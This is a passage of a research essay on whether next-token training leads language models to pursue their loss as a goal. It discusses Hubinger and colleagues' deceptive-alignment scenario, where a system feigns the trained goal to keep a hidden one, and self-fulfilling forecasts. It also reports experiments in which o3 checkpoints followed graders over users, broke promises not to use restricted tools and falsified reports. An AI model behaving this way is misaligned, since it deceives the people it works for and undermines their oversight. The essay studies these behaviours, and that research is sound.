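L* = H(Y | C, W) + E_C[Σ_x π_x JS_x(C)]

Here Y is the next token, C is the context and W is the state of the world. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew the state of the world. The second is the uncertainty added by merging states. For each group x of merged states, π_x is the group's probability, and JS_x is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities differ between states in the group. It is zero only if every state in the group gives the same probabilities.

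Suppose a story has made clear whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and the two days are equally common in the training text. The next token after "the museum is" is always "closed" or "open", and it is "closed" 90 percent of the time on Mondays and 10 percent on Tuesdays. A network that distinguishes the days can reach an average loss of 0.325 nats in this context. A network that merges them can at best give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats is the Jensen–Shannon term.

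If no continuation in the training text depended on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday, a network could merge those two days without increasing its loss. Dalla Riva proves that the simplest encoding with the lowest possible loss keeps exactly the distinctions that affect next-token probabilities in training. A preference for simplicity could also remove some of these distinctions. If only one context in a hundred concerned the museum, distinguishing Monday from Tuesday would lower the loss by less than 0.004 nats on average, and a slight preference for simpler encodings could outweigh that.

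Dalla Riva also trained small transformers on Lisp, a programming language with many nested brackets, and varied how much of the training code kept its brackets. The test measured how much better each model predicted correct code than code with its brackets shuffled. Models that had never seen brackets showed almost no difference (−0.002). The difference was 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. The training code had no labels marking it as correct, so the models learned the distinction because it helped them predict tokens.

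The theorem uses the loss only to compare encodings. An optimal network has to distinguish Monday from Tuesday, but it doesn't have to distinguish high from low values of its own loss unless doing so helps it predict tokens. Surprise can help a limited network predict tokens, but it would add nothing for an ideal predictor, because the earlier text already contains all the information that determines the surprise.

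The theorem covers less than the term "world-tracking representations" might suggest. It assumes that the network makes the best possible use of its encoding, and Dalla Riva notes that it doesn't show that gradient descent will find such an encoding. It also counts two states as encoded differently only if they lead to different outputs, regardless of the network's internal states. A probe that finds entropy or surprise inside a network therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem.

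### The concept of cross-entropy

Dalla Riva's result does give a reason to expect one representation of the loss, the textbook concept. Cross-entropy appears in papers, textbooks and training logs, and predicting that text well requires distinguishing, for example, a model whose loss is falling from one whose loss is rising. A language model would learn this concept from text, just as it would learn the concept of inclusive fitness, so the short path from output to loss would not explain why the concept was easy to learn.

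A model that can define cross-entropy and calculate it for new probabilities has the concept, but the concept may not be connected to the model's own uncertainty or surprise. Similarly, a student can learn the formula for blood pressure without being able to sense their own. To test for a connection, researchers could steer a model's representation of surprise and ask the model how well it is predicting the text. If its answers changed accordingly, its concept of prediction error would be at least partly connected to its own errors.

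Some evidence suggests that models can report on themselves. According to G. and Lindsey, Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a stronger model trained on the same data. Lindsey showed in 2026 that models can detect and report concepts that researchers have added to their internal states. Both results make it more plausible that a model could report something about its loss, though neither concerns the loss directly.

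G. and Lindsey's own experiment on reports suggests the opposite. They told Llama that researchers might have written the start of its answer, then asked it to answer a question and judge whether the researchers had done so. In one case, they asked the model to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". Across five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had written the opening. They then replaced the model's stored states for the question with states from a question about haggis, and did the same for the other topics. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

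G. and Lindsey repeated the replacement using only the part of its effect that lay in the directions for entropy and surprise, and the model's answer did not change. The rest of the effect alone reproduced the full result. So although Llama had a representation of surprise that affected its confidence, it did not use that representation to judge whether it had written the text. Judging authorship is a different task from judging prediction error, and G. and Lindsey point out that their models are well behind the most capable ones. But if reports about the loss work similarly, a model could explain cross-entropy and respond to its own surprise without connecting the two.

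## Whether training through outputs rewards pursuing the loss

Even if a network can represent its loss, something would still have to make low loss its goal. Next-token loss can shape the network only through the probabilities it outputs, so training will strengthen this goal if having it improves those probabilities. If the goal has no effect on them, the loss won't cause training to add or remove it.

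### How the error reaches an internal state

The gradient on the logits is a list of errors, the network's probabilities minus the one-hot list for the actual token. To find the gradient on an internal number h, backpropagation multiplies each error by the effect of h on that logit and adds up the results:

∂loss/∂h = Σ_i (p_i − t_i) × ∂z_i/∂h

Here t_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the errors are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090 if the second token comes next. The table shows the gradient on four internal numbers that affect the logits in different ways.

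| Effect of raising the number by one | Gradient | What gradient descent does |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the second logit by one and lowers the first by one | −1.420 | Raises the number |
| Raises the third logit by one | 0.090 | Lowers the number slightly |
| Raises all three logits by one | 0 | Nothing |
| Changes no logit | 0 | Nothing |

Raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities the same, so it doesn't affect the loss. In a transformer, an internal state can also affect predictions at later positions, and the full gradient adds a similar sum for each of those positions. If a state changes no probability at any position, the gradient with respect to it is zero. The parameters that produce the state then get no gradient through it, because the chain rule multiplies their effect on the state by zero.

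Likewise, if some internal state amounted to a motive, such as wanting low loss, the gradient would strengthen it only to the extent that it improved the probabilities, because the formula has no term that rewards a state for being about the loss.

Developers usually also apply weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, regardless of how the parameter affects the output. At 0.01 percent per update, a parameter changed only by weight decay would keep 37 percent of its size after 10,000 updates and less than 1 percent after 50,000. A goal that had its own parameters and no effect on predictions would therefore fade, but a goal built from parameters that the network also needs for prediction could last. Hubinger and colleagues describe this kind of selection on a network's internals as very coarse. They consider finer methods that would inspect a network for unwanted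 goals during training, but warn that these might have to be better at finding problems than the network is at hiding them.

### Motives under natural selection

Natural selection has the same limitation. Suppose two squirrels behave identically, but one buries nuts because it has an urge to, and the other because it foresees the winter and wants to survive it. They will on average leave equally many offspring, so selection can't favor either motive. It can favor one only where their behavior differs. For example, if people fed both squirrels all winter, the one with foresight could stop burying nuts and save its energy, while the other would carry on.

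A motive can also use an animal's energy even when it doesn't change behavior. Foresight requires brain tissue, which uses energy, so a squirrel that plans has to gain enough from planning to make up for that. A standard transformer does the same number of calculations on an input of a given length, whatever its parameters are, so a useless goal only takes up capacity that the model could have used for something else.

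Gradient descent assigns credit much more precisely than natural selection, but both do so only for effects on the output. The loss depends so directly on the output that we can tell which outputs would have been better, but we can't tell from this why the network produced the ones it did.

### Three predictors with the same belief

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster announces probabilities, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both.

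Log loss is not only proper but *strictly* proper, meaning that every report other than the true belief has a higher expected penalty. If b_i is the forecaster's belief about outcome i and r_i is its report, then

expected loss = −Σ b_i log r_i = −Σ b_i log b_i + Σ b_i log(b_i / r_i)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the belief, which the report can't change. The second sum is the divergence between belief and report, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. *Entropy and Belief Networks* (2013) gives the same result with the sign reversed, because it treats the log probability as a reward.

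Suppose a predictor estimates the probabilities of three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. By those estimates, its expected loss is 0.802 nats if it outputs them unchanged and 0.835 nats if it outputs 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 instead. Exaggerating therefore raises its expected loss by 0.033 nats.

A direct predictor and a loss-pursuing predictor with this belief would both report it. So would an *instrumental predictor*, a system that predicts well as a means to some other end.

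| Predictor | Why it reports 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | When it might report something else |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Its parameters turn the context into those numbers | When its learned rules fail on an unfamiliar context |
| Loss-pursuing | It expects those numbers to give the lowest loss | When it could get a lower loss by influencing what it has to predict |
| Instrumental | Low loss serves its other end, such as preserving its goals through training | When low loss no longer serves that end |

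On training text, all three get the same loss on every token and the same gradient on their logits. More varied text wouldn't distinguish them, because reporting honestly is best whatever the belief. By contrast, a single maze with a blue door could reveal the goal of the agent that learned to walk to red doors.

Some scores would make these predictors give different reports. Suppose a predictor earned a reward equal to the probability it gave the actual token. In the example, reporting its belief would earn 0.54 on average, while reporting 100 percent for the first token would earn 0.7. A predictor that consulted this score would therefore exaggerate and do better than one that reported its belief. Under log loss, a predictor that already reports its belief gains nothing by consulting the score.

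The predictor's expected loss depends on its own belief, which may be wrong, whereas training uses the loss on actual text. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that the same logic applies to training, because a trained model's average score is best only when its probabilities match those of the data. Training can therefore move a network's probabilities toward those of the data even if the network does not pursue a better score.

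### When a goal could earn credit

Training might still strengthen a goal while a network is learning. Suppose a network has a correct internal belief, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but its output stage outputs 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Another component calculates the change to the logits that would minimize expected loss under the belief. A parameter g controls how much of this correction reaches the output, from none at g = 0 to all at g = 1.

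The full correction changes the three logits by −0.134, 0.288 and 0.693. At g = 0, the average errors on the logits are 0.1, −0.05 and −0.05. Multiplying each correction by the error on the same logit and adding the results gives a gradient on g of about −0.062. Gradient descent therefore raises g, because the component that aims at low loss improves the report.

Gradient descent would also adjust the output stage. If the output stage learned to report the belief correctly by itself, the correction and the gradient on g would both shrink to zero. The network would then contain a component that aimed at low loss but made no correction. If g reached 1 first, the report would already be right and the average errors would be zero, so the network might go on relying on the component.

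The example assumes that the component already exists. Training would first have to build it, and its calculation of expected loss is useful only once it is connected to the output. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of *reachability*. Gradient descent makes small local improvements, so it is unlikely to find a mechanism that helps only when most of its parts are in place. A better output stage is easier to reach, because each small change to it can improve the report.

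The loss depends directly on a predictor's outputs, which makes it easier to pursue but also leaves less to gain by pursuing it, because a predictor that already reports its belief would only add a step by consulting the goal.

### Instrumentality

The Alignment Forum author porby makes a related argument about *instrumentality*, the degree to which a system reaches a goal through intermediate steps that it doesn't value for themselves. An agent that gets a reward only after thousands of moves in a game must learn a policy made up almost entirely of such steps. A predictor that is scored on each prediction doesn't need to take any steps outside its own computation.

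porby's point doesn't depend on the name of the training method. Developers could in principle train a predictor by reinforcement learning, with rewards that approximate the gradient of the loss by sampling. It would take much longer, but porby expects that it could produce an equivalent predictor. The result might be very different if the predictor had to explore a building, collect clues, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters before it could output a prediction. The formula for its loss could stay the same, but training would now reward it for overcoming obstacles to making the prediction. porby thinks that such a system would be much more likely to take steps toward good predictions in other settings too.

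porby's *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" develops this into a definition. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. If it has preferences at all, they concern only which output it gives for each input. It controls its outputs completely, so it has no reason to change anything else. This alone wouldn't make a system safe. The *FAQ* imagines a machine with a switch that selects either a program that does nothing or one that seeks terrible outcomes, and accepts that the machine has no unconditional preferences. The full definition therefore also requires that a random sample of the system's behavior be very unlikely to contain a dangerous optimizer.

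In the comments on the *FAQ*, porby distinguishes a system that performs Bayesian inference from one that wants to perform it. The latter might try to acquire resources to do more inference. When a commenter asks how anyone could tell a system without goals from one that wants to appear to have none, porby answers that a system counts as goal-agnostic if it behaves without goals in all circumstances, however it works inside.

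By this standard, some loss-pursuing predictors are goal-agnostic. A predictor that wanted only the lowest expected loss on its current prediction would just report its belief. One that wanted low average loss on all its future predictions might prefer a world full of easy text, and one that wanted a low number in the training log might prefer to edit the log. On fixed text, all three would output the same probabilities, so the loss doesn't determine how far a predictor's goal extends. Instrumentality gives a reason to expect that next-token training won't teach a network the skills needed to pursue the broader goals, but less reason to expect that the network won't have those goals.

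porby also points out that no existing pure predictor visibly takes steps to make its predictions come true. This is evidence against broad goals combined with the ability to act on them. It doesn't count against a narrow goal of low loss on the current token, which would never lead to such steps.

The comments also compare predictors with evolved organisms. porby describes natural selection as reinforcement learning with a sparse and distant reward, which allows many kinds of creature, including ones that don't maximize inclusive fitness. A commenter questions whether the reward is sparse and distant for viruses. A virus has a far shorter path to reproduction than a human does, yet it copies itself without wanting anything, so a fixed mechanism may be enough when the path is short.

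### Reward as a cause of learning

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a reward shapes how a system thinks but does not generally become what the system wants. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press leads to an update that strengthens the computations behind the behavior, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the update cannot strengthen thoughts about it.

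Turner argues that even if the robot later learned that the button causes these updates, it would have no reason to press the button itself. It cares about putting trash away, and it could foresee that rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. Turner counts a system as a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

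Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting trash into cans, as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. If so, selection for high reward is not enough reason to expect systems that want high reward. Turner also cites evolution, but the path from behavior to reproductive success was long, so that example can't show that a shorter path would make no difference.

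Turner's argument was mainly about reinforcement learning, though Turner thinks losses shape cognition in a similar way. A reinforcement learner mostly learns from what it happens to try. In next-token training, the gradient of the loss covers every possible token, including those the network gave very low probability, so training can strengthen a good prediction without the network first having to produce it by luck.

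The task and the score are also harder to separate for a predictor. Putting trash in a can is different from having someone press a button, but giving the actual token a high probability and getting a low loss on it are the same event described in two ways. To apply Turner's test to a predictor, researchers would have to offer it a choice between predicting well and, for example, making the training program record a false loss of zero. Training on fixed text never offers this choice, so it neither rewards nor penalizes a preference for the false record.

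Critics object that whether reward becomes a target depends on the algorithm. If programmers build an agent to plan by maximizing an explicit reward function, reward is its target by design. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, but doubts that AIXI is a good model of the systems people train. A language model is not built to plan this way either, so it would have to learn any such planning.

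### Goals as compact programs

The best case for expecting explicit goals is that they can replace many separate rules. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a long maze. A list of every turn is long, while a general procedure for finding a path can be short. A training process that favors short descriptions might therefore produce the search procedure, even if it used only one maze.

They also offer a simple model of when searching pays. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the situations. The total for each situation is

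(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, which gives each situation 102.5 bits, compared with 100 without searching. With 40 situations, the best x is 20, which gives each situation 35 bits, compared with 25. Searching contributes about 5 percent of the bits with 10 situations and 57 percent with 40. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and real contexts are not completely distinct, but text contains an enormous variety of situations.

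habryka and dxu, in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, discuss a similar idea. dxu suggests that a system comes to represent a goal when describing the desired outcome is easier than describing all the acceptable ways to reach it. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but they eventually fail as tasks become more complex. habryka replies that search usually involves repeated steps, which are hard to fit into the single pass a transformer makes for each token. dxu answers that a human brain can also do only so much in half a second. dxu adds that AlphaZero's network outputs only the probabilities for its next move, but probably looks further ahead internally, because it trained to match the results of a search.

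This case for search is plausible, but it supports goals other than low loss. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network might search for moves that lead to checkmate. To predict what a person will write, it might need something like the person's own motives, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. In both cases, the search helps because it improves the network's belief about the next token. "Minimize the loss" is a compact description of what the network should do, but it contains no information about chess or people, and choosing what to report is trivial once the network has worked out its belief.

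habryka does sketch how low loss itself might become a goal. A model might care about predicting the next token, and with enough scale a single pass could be enough for planning and instrumental goals in pursuit of that. A little further training might then redirect the same machinery toward whole answers. habryka is somewhat sympathetic to this story but also confused by it, and finds it hard to make explicit why the machinery would transfer. The story starts with a model that already cares about prediction, so it doesn't explain why training would produce one.

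### Directing limited computation

A network has limited capacity, and an estimate of its expected loss could help it allocate that capacity. For example, it might copy from earlier text where that seems to work and use memorized facts elsewhere. Such a network would be selecting among its internal computations because of their effect on the loss, which comes close to pursuing the loss.

A network that made these choices by comparing expected losses would have a problem with overconfidence. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one method reports them correctly while another reports 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

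| Method | Expected loss by its own probabilities | Average loss on actual text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.802 nats | 0.802 nats |
| Overconfident | 0.112 nats | 1.396 nats |

A network that chose the method with the lower expected loss would choose the overconfident one, and its actual loss would rise by 0.594 nats. Training would penalize this and favor a rule based on how reliable each method was, such as "copy when the text has started to repeat". The network could follow that rule without having the loss as a goal, though it would need information about the text and its own abilities.

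The estimate could still be useful if it was accurate. A network might learn to predict its actual loss under each method and choose the method with the lowest prediction, instead of learning a separate rule for each kind of text. With many methods and many kinds of text, this could be more compact. It seems the most plausible way for next-token training to reward something like pursuing the loss. But the resulting goal would be narrow, since the network would use it only to choose how to process the current context. It would also compete with direct rules that reduce the loss without estimating it, like those behind the neurons that regulate entropy.

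### What equal outputs leave open

If several kinds of predictor have the same outputs, they also have the same loss. Which kind training produces then depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training process to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. This bias can come from the network's design, the starting values of its parameters, weight decay, or the path that gradient descent takes.

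Networks with the same outputs can learn at different speeds. Suppose one network computes a logit as w × x, with w = 1, and another computes it as u × v × x. Their outputs are the same whether u and v are both 1, or u is 4 and v is 0.25. But after the same small training step, the second network's logit changes about twice as much as the first's if u and v are both 1, and about 16 times as much if u is 4 and v is 0.25. The extra multiplication changes how fast the network learns, even though it adds nothing to what the network can compute. So showing that a goal adds an unnecessary step doesn't prove that training will avoid that goal.

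Hubinger and colleagues expect almost all training processes to favor simple solutions. They suggest that a preference for short descriptions would encourage internal optimizers, while a preference for fast computation would discourage them because searching takes time. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take for each token, which seems to favor the direct predictor. But no one knows how to measure the simplicity of a goal in a network's parameters well enough to be confident.

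Some writers go further and argue that any capable system with long-term goals would score well during training to protect those goals, so training puts no pressure on what the goals are, and they will be more or less random. Many more possible goals would lead an instrumental predictor to predict well than the single goal of low loss. But inductive bias depends on how easily training can reach the parameters that implement a goal, not on how many goals are possible. The count also leaves out direct predictors, which have no long-term goals. It is a good reason not to infer that low loss is a network's goal just because the network achieves it, but it doesn't show how likely a network is to have a hidden goal.

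### Learning about the loss during training

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalizing an objective from modeling it, partly by how information about the objective gets into a system. Training builds an internalized objective into the system's own goal, whereas a modeled objective is a fact the system may learn from its input. They also describe an intermediate case, in which training changes the goal so that it points to the system's model of the objective. The system's goal would then be to do whatever its training scored, and it would use its knowledge to work out what that was.

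The difference in route is less clear for a language model, because its training text is both its input and the source of its parameter updates. The model learns about cross-entropy through training because this knowledge helps it predict text about machine learning, though it doesn't help it predict a page about Swedish lakes.

Biologists formulated the concept of inclusive fitness only in the 1960s, much too late for it to affect how selection shaped basic human motives. Each person also develops most of their motives before they can understand the concept. A language model, however, can read about its loss while training is still changing all its parameters. The best argument that this timing matters is that if the model already has a concept of cross-entropy, training would only need to connect a goal to that concept, which might be much easier than building the goal from nothing.

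But a pointer gets credit only if it also improves the output. Selection could now favor humans who want to maximize their inclusive fitness, because most people's behavior is so far from maximizing it. A man who knew about inclusive fitness and had this desire might donate to every sperm bank that would take him. He could leave far more descendants than other people, and if the desire was partly heritable, it would become more common. A network that already reports its beliefs has no such room for improvement. If it knew the formula for its loss and wanted to minimize it, it would still report 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

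Knowing the loss could also help an instrumental predictor keep a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The robot is trained for two episodes, then runs for three more without further training. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the three that follow.

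This strategy, which they call *deceptive alignment*, requires the system to care about what happens after its parameters change, know what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Reading about the loss would help it learn what training selects for. Once the system cooperates fully, its real goal has hardly any effect on its output, so training does little to change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues say that the goal may then "crystallize", changing only through random drift and any pressure toward simplicity. They also note that a system might learn to model the objective before training has corrected its goal, and that the correction might then never happen.

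The robot has a reason to behave badly in training, since it could go straight to B. A predictor on fixed text has much less reason to predict badly, because its output affects only its loss and the updates to its own parameters. Knowing about the loss would change its predictions only if it would otherwise sacrifice accuracy to influence those updates. It also could not stop the updates by predicting perfectly, since even correct probabilities produce a nonzero gradient for each token.

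The timing seems to matter little while next-token training continues. It may matter more afterward, because the model already has the knowledge when developers start to reward it for whole answers. Turner originally assumed that a system would have no knowledge of reward early in reinforcement learning, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In 2025 Turner withdrew that assumption for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. When a model can choose between answers with different scores, thinking about the score can change what it writes, and training can then strengthen or weaken that thinking.

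## What trained predictors and reinforcement-trained agents do

Comparing the behavior of base models and agents can test the closeness argument. *Base models* have had only next-token training, in which a model can affect its score only through the probabilities it assigns to fixed text. *Agents* have also had reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as writing a program. A *grader*, usually another program or model, scores the agent at the end of each task, and the agent can affect that score in many ways.

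If systems are more likely to pursue a score that depends directly on their behavior, base models should take opportunities to lower their loss more often than agents take opportunities to raise their scores. But a less direct link could instead lead a system to model its score explicitly, in which case agents should pursue their scores more than predictors do. A score at the end of a long task depends on many actions, so an agent may do better if it works out how the grader decides. Training may then strengthen that reasoning, whereas a predictor that already reports its belief gains nothing from it.

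Researchers can test either prediction only in situations where pursuing the score changes what a model does. Agents are often in such situations, but a predictor is in one only when its output can affect what it has to predict.

### When a predictor's outputs become its inputs

When a model writes text, its output affects what it has to predict next, which never happens under teacher forcing.

Suppose human writers continue a certain text with word A 60 percent of the time and with word B 40 percent of the time. The word after A is hard to predict, with an entropy of 2 nats, and the word after B is easy, with an entropy of 0.1 nats. A direct predictor gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 whether it is reading or writing. When it writes, its expected loss over the two words is

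0.67 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.91 nats

where 0.67 is the entropy of the first choice. A predictor that pursued low loss on the text it was writing could give B a probability of almost 1 and expect a loss of only about 0.1 nats. On human text the same move would be very costly, because A would come next 60 percent of the time. Even a predictor that pursued low loss on one word at a time would have a reason to be nearly certain, since the program picks the word from the predictor's own probabilities.

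If base models pursued low loss on their own writing, that writing should be unusually predictable. But in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman and colleagues (2019) found that the entropy of generated text rose with its length, both for GPT-2 and for an older kind of network. Cao and colleagues, who saw the same rise in much larger base models, suggest that a model sometimes picks a token it rarely saw in training and then has to continue from unfamiliar text. Larger models should be better at steering toward predictable text, if they steer at all, but on prose their entropy rose about as much as that of small models. On code it rose less than for small models, which fits Cao and colleagues' explanation, because rare tokens should become less of a problem more quickly in code as training data grows.

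This is fairly good evidence against strong steering toward easy text, but the accumulating errors could hide weak steering. A base model might also not distinguish its own output from other text. G. and Lindsey found that the base version of Llama was hardly more confident on its own text than on text from other models, so it may treat both as text to predict. A base model's goal, if it has one, might also cover only the kind of text it trained on.

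A mild preference for predictable continuations would not necessarily make a model worse at predicting human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can lower a model's entropy to match its loss on human text without increasing that loss. The procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it is likely to be. A loss-pursuing writer would do something similar, but the procedure stops when the entropy matches the loss. It requires a separate model that accurately predicts future entropy, and it is impractical to run. Next-token loss therefore does not rule out all steering of this kind, but base models do not seem to have learned enough of it to keep their entropy from rising.

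Training a model further to follow instructions lowers the entropy of its output. Rewards for whole answers can encourage a model to choose early tokens that make a good ending likely, but people may also prefer coherent answers, which tend to be more predictable. An informal online experiment tried to separate avoidance of unpredictable text from other causes. The experimenter asked chat models to guess whether a hidden number was 1 or 0, answering "1" for 1 and a string of random letters for 0. Over about ten tries with each wording, GPT-4 never wrote the random letters, although it guessed evenly when both answers were ordinary words. Claude 3 always wrote them. Both models had received further training as assistants, and they departed from an even split in opposite directions, so the results probably reflect habits from that training.

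### Repetitive loops

Generated text sometimes gets stuck repeating the same sentence. A predictor that pursued low loss on its own text might well aim for such a loop, because each repetition is easy to predict. A direct predictor would also produce loops, because in human text a passage that has already appeared several times, such as a chorus or a legal notice, is likely to appear again. A network that learns to copy from earlier text will become more confident with each repetition, just as GPT-2 Small became very confident when a passage started over.

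The program that picks the tokens can make this worse. If it always picks the most probable token, it will choose a repetition whenever that is even slightly more probable than the alternatives. Overconfidence also contributes. Cao and colleagues note that overconfident models write repetitive text and that underconfident ones write incoherent text.

A more informative experiment would use contexts with nothing to copy. Researchers could look for points where some continuations lead to much more predictable text than others, and check whether a base model produces those continuations more often than human writers do. If it did, they would still need to show that the model's estimate of later uncertainty caused the difference.

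### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can also affect the world outside the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts stock prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a decline, they may sell and cause one.

Suppose a stock has a 0.3 probability of falling if the model forecasts a probability of 0.5 or less, but a higher forecast would start a sell-off and raise the probability to 0.95. Two forecasts, 0.3 and 0.95, are then self-consistent, meaning each equals the probability that results from announcing it.

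| Forecast of a decline | Probability after people read it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 nats |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 nats |

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports when the report can't affect the outcome. Here, both forecasts are honest, but the second has a much lower expected loss. A loss-pursuing predictor that understood its influence would announce 0.95 and cause the sell-off. It would not need a long-term goal, because the current prediction gets the lower loss. Self-fulfilling predictions are therefore a better test than steering toward easy text later, which a predictor with a narrow goal might have no reason to do.

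*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a predictor with a narrow goal might still sometimes influence what it predicts. If people feed a model's output back into it to make a chain of predictions, the model may be unable to tell which prediction it is making. It could then choose outputs that make the other predictions easier, because any of them might be the one it is making.

Training on historical text does little to determine what a model would do in these cases, so its behavior depends on how that training generalizes. The training gives the model no incentive to take its influence into account, but no incentive to ignore it either, because the text contains no cases in which a prediction should have had an effect and didn't.

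A model that made a self-fulfilling prediction might not be pursuing low loss. Training text includes people thinking about how others will react to their forecasts, and a direct predictor could imitate that reasoning and settle on either self-consistent value. Repeatedly choosing the value with the lower expected loss would be stronger evidence that the model was pursuing low loss, especially if it did so only when it expected people to read the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes guarding against self-fulfilling predictions by asking a model to predict a world in which nobody sees its output. Comparing those forecasts with ordinary ones would also test for such predictions, though the paper's discussion is theoretical.

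### Learners that can change their future inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments with much simpler learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behavior would improve a learner's score but the learning algorithm does not lead the learner to adopt it.

In their simplest test, a learner has to predict two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. However, if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, for a total of 2. A learner that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second has a total of only about 1.25, because its forecasts for the first number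 are less accurate but it makes no error on the second.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to sacrifice accuracy for easier inputs later, because it calculates how a forecast affects the current error but not the next step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Learners that happened to forecast more than 0.5 had lower errors, so they were copied more often. With large populations, this often produced learners that made the trade.

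Learners sometimes cooperated even without an outer round of selection. In another test, Krueger and colleagues gave a learner the choice to defect for a higher reward now or cooperate for a higher reward at the next step. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and set it to count only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, the learner still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so rewards caused by the previous action distorted its estimate of each action's value.

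Another experiment simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among the more accurate recommenders, those trained this way caused more of this change than the others. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they did not benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

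The learner in the first test consists of two adjustable numbers. It can't represent its loss, so it can't pursue low loss as a goal, yet selection gave it behavior that looks like planning. Steering toward easy inputs therefore doesn't by itself show that a learner has low loss as a goal. The experiments also suggest that steering depends on the whole training process, including how developers choose between versions of a model. If versions of a language model could influence the text that developers test them on, choosing the version with the lowest loss might favor steering even though gradient descent did not.

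### Agents that follow their graders

Developers and evaluators have much more evidence about agents. The main difficulty is that an agent that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically when the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of the model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain feature and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. If f is the feature, the measure is

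grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model might treat it as false in a prompt, or identify the prompt as a test.

They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a run that trained it for capabilities, without safety training. The first experiments used harmless features of code, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as reinforcement learning went on. Its choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

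Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each percentage based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
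| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training on documents describing a grader that rewarded completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, while documents describing one that rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The gap also grew in a second evaluation, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

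Højmark and colleagues also read the reasoning that two of the checkpoints wrote before acting. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent. In one example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

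Similar reasoning appears in models from other developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal states detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. This is weaker evidence than a grader gap, because a model can be aware of a grader without changing its behavior.

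### Agents that exploit their graders

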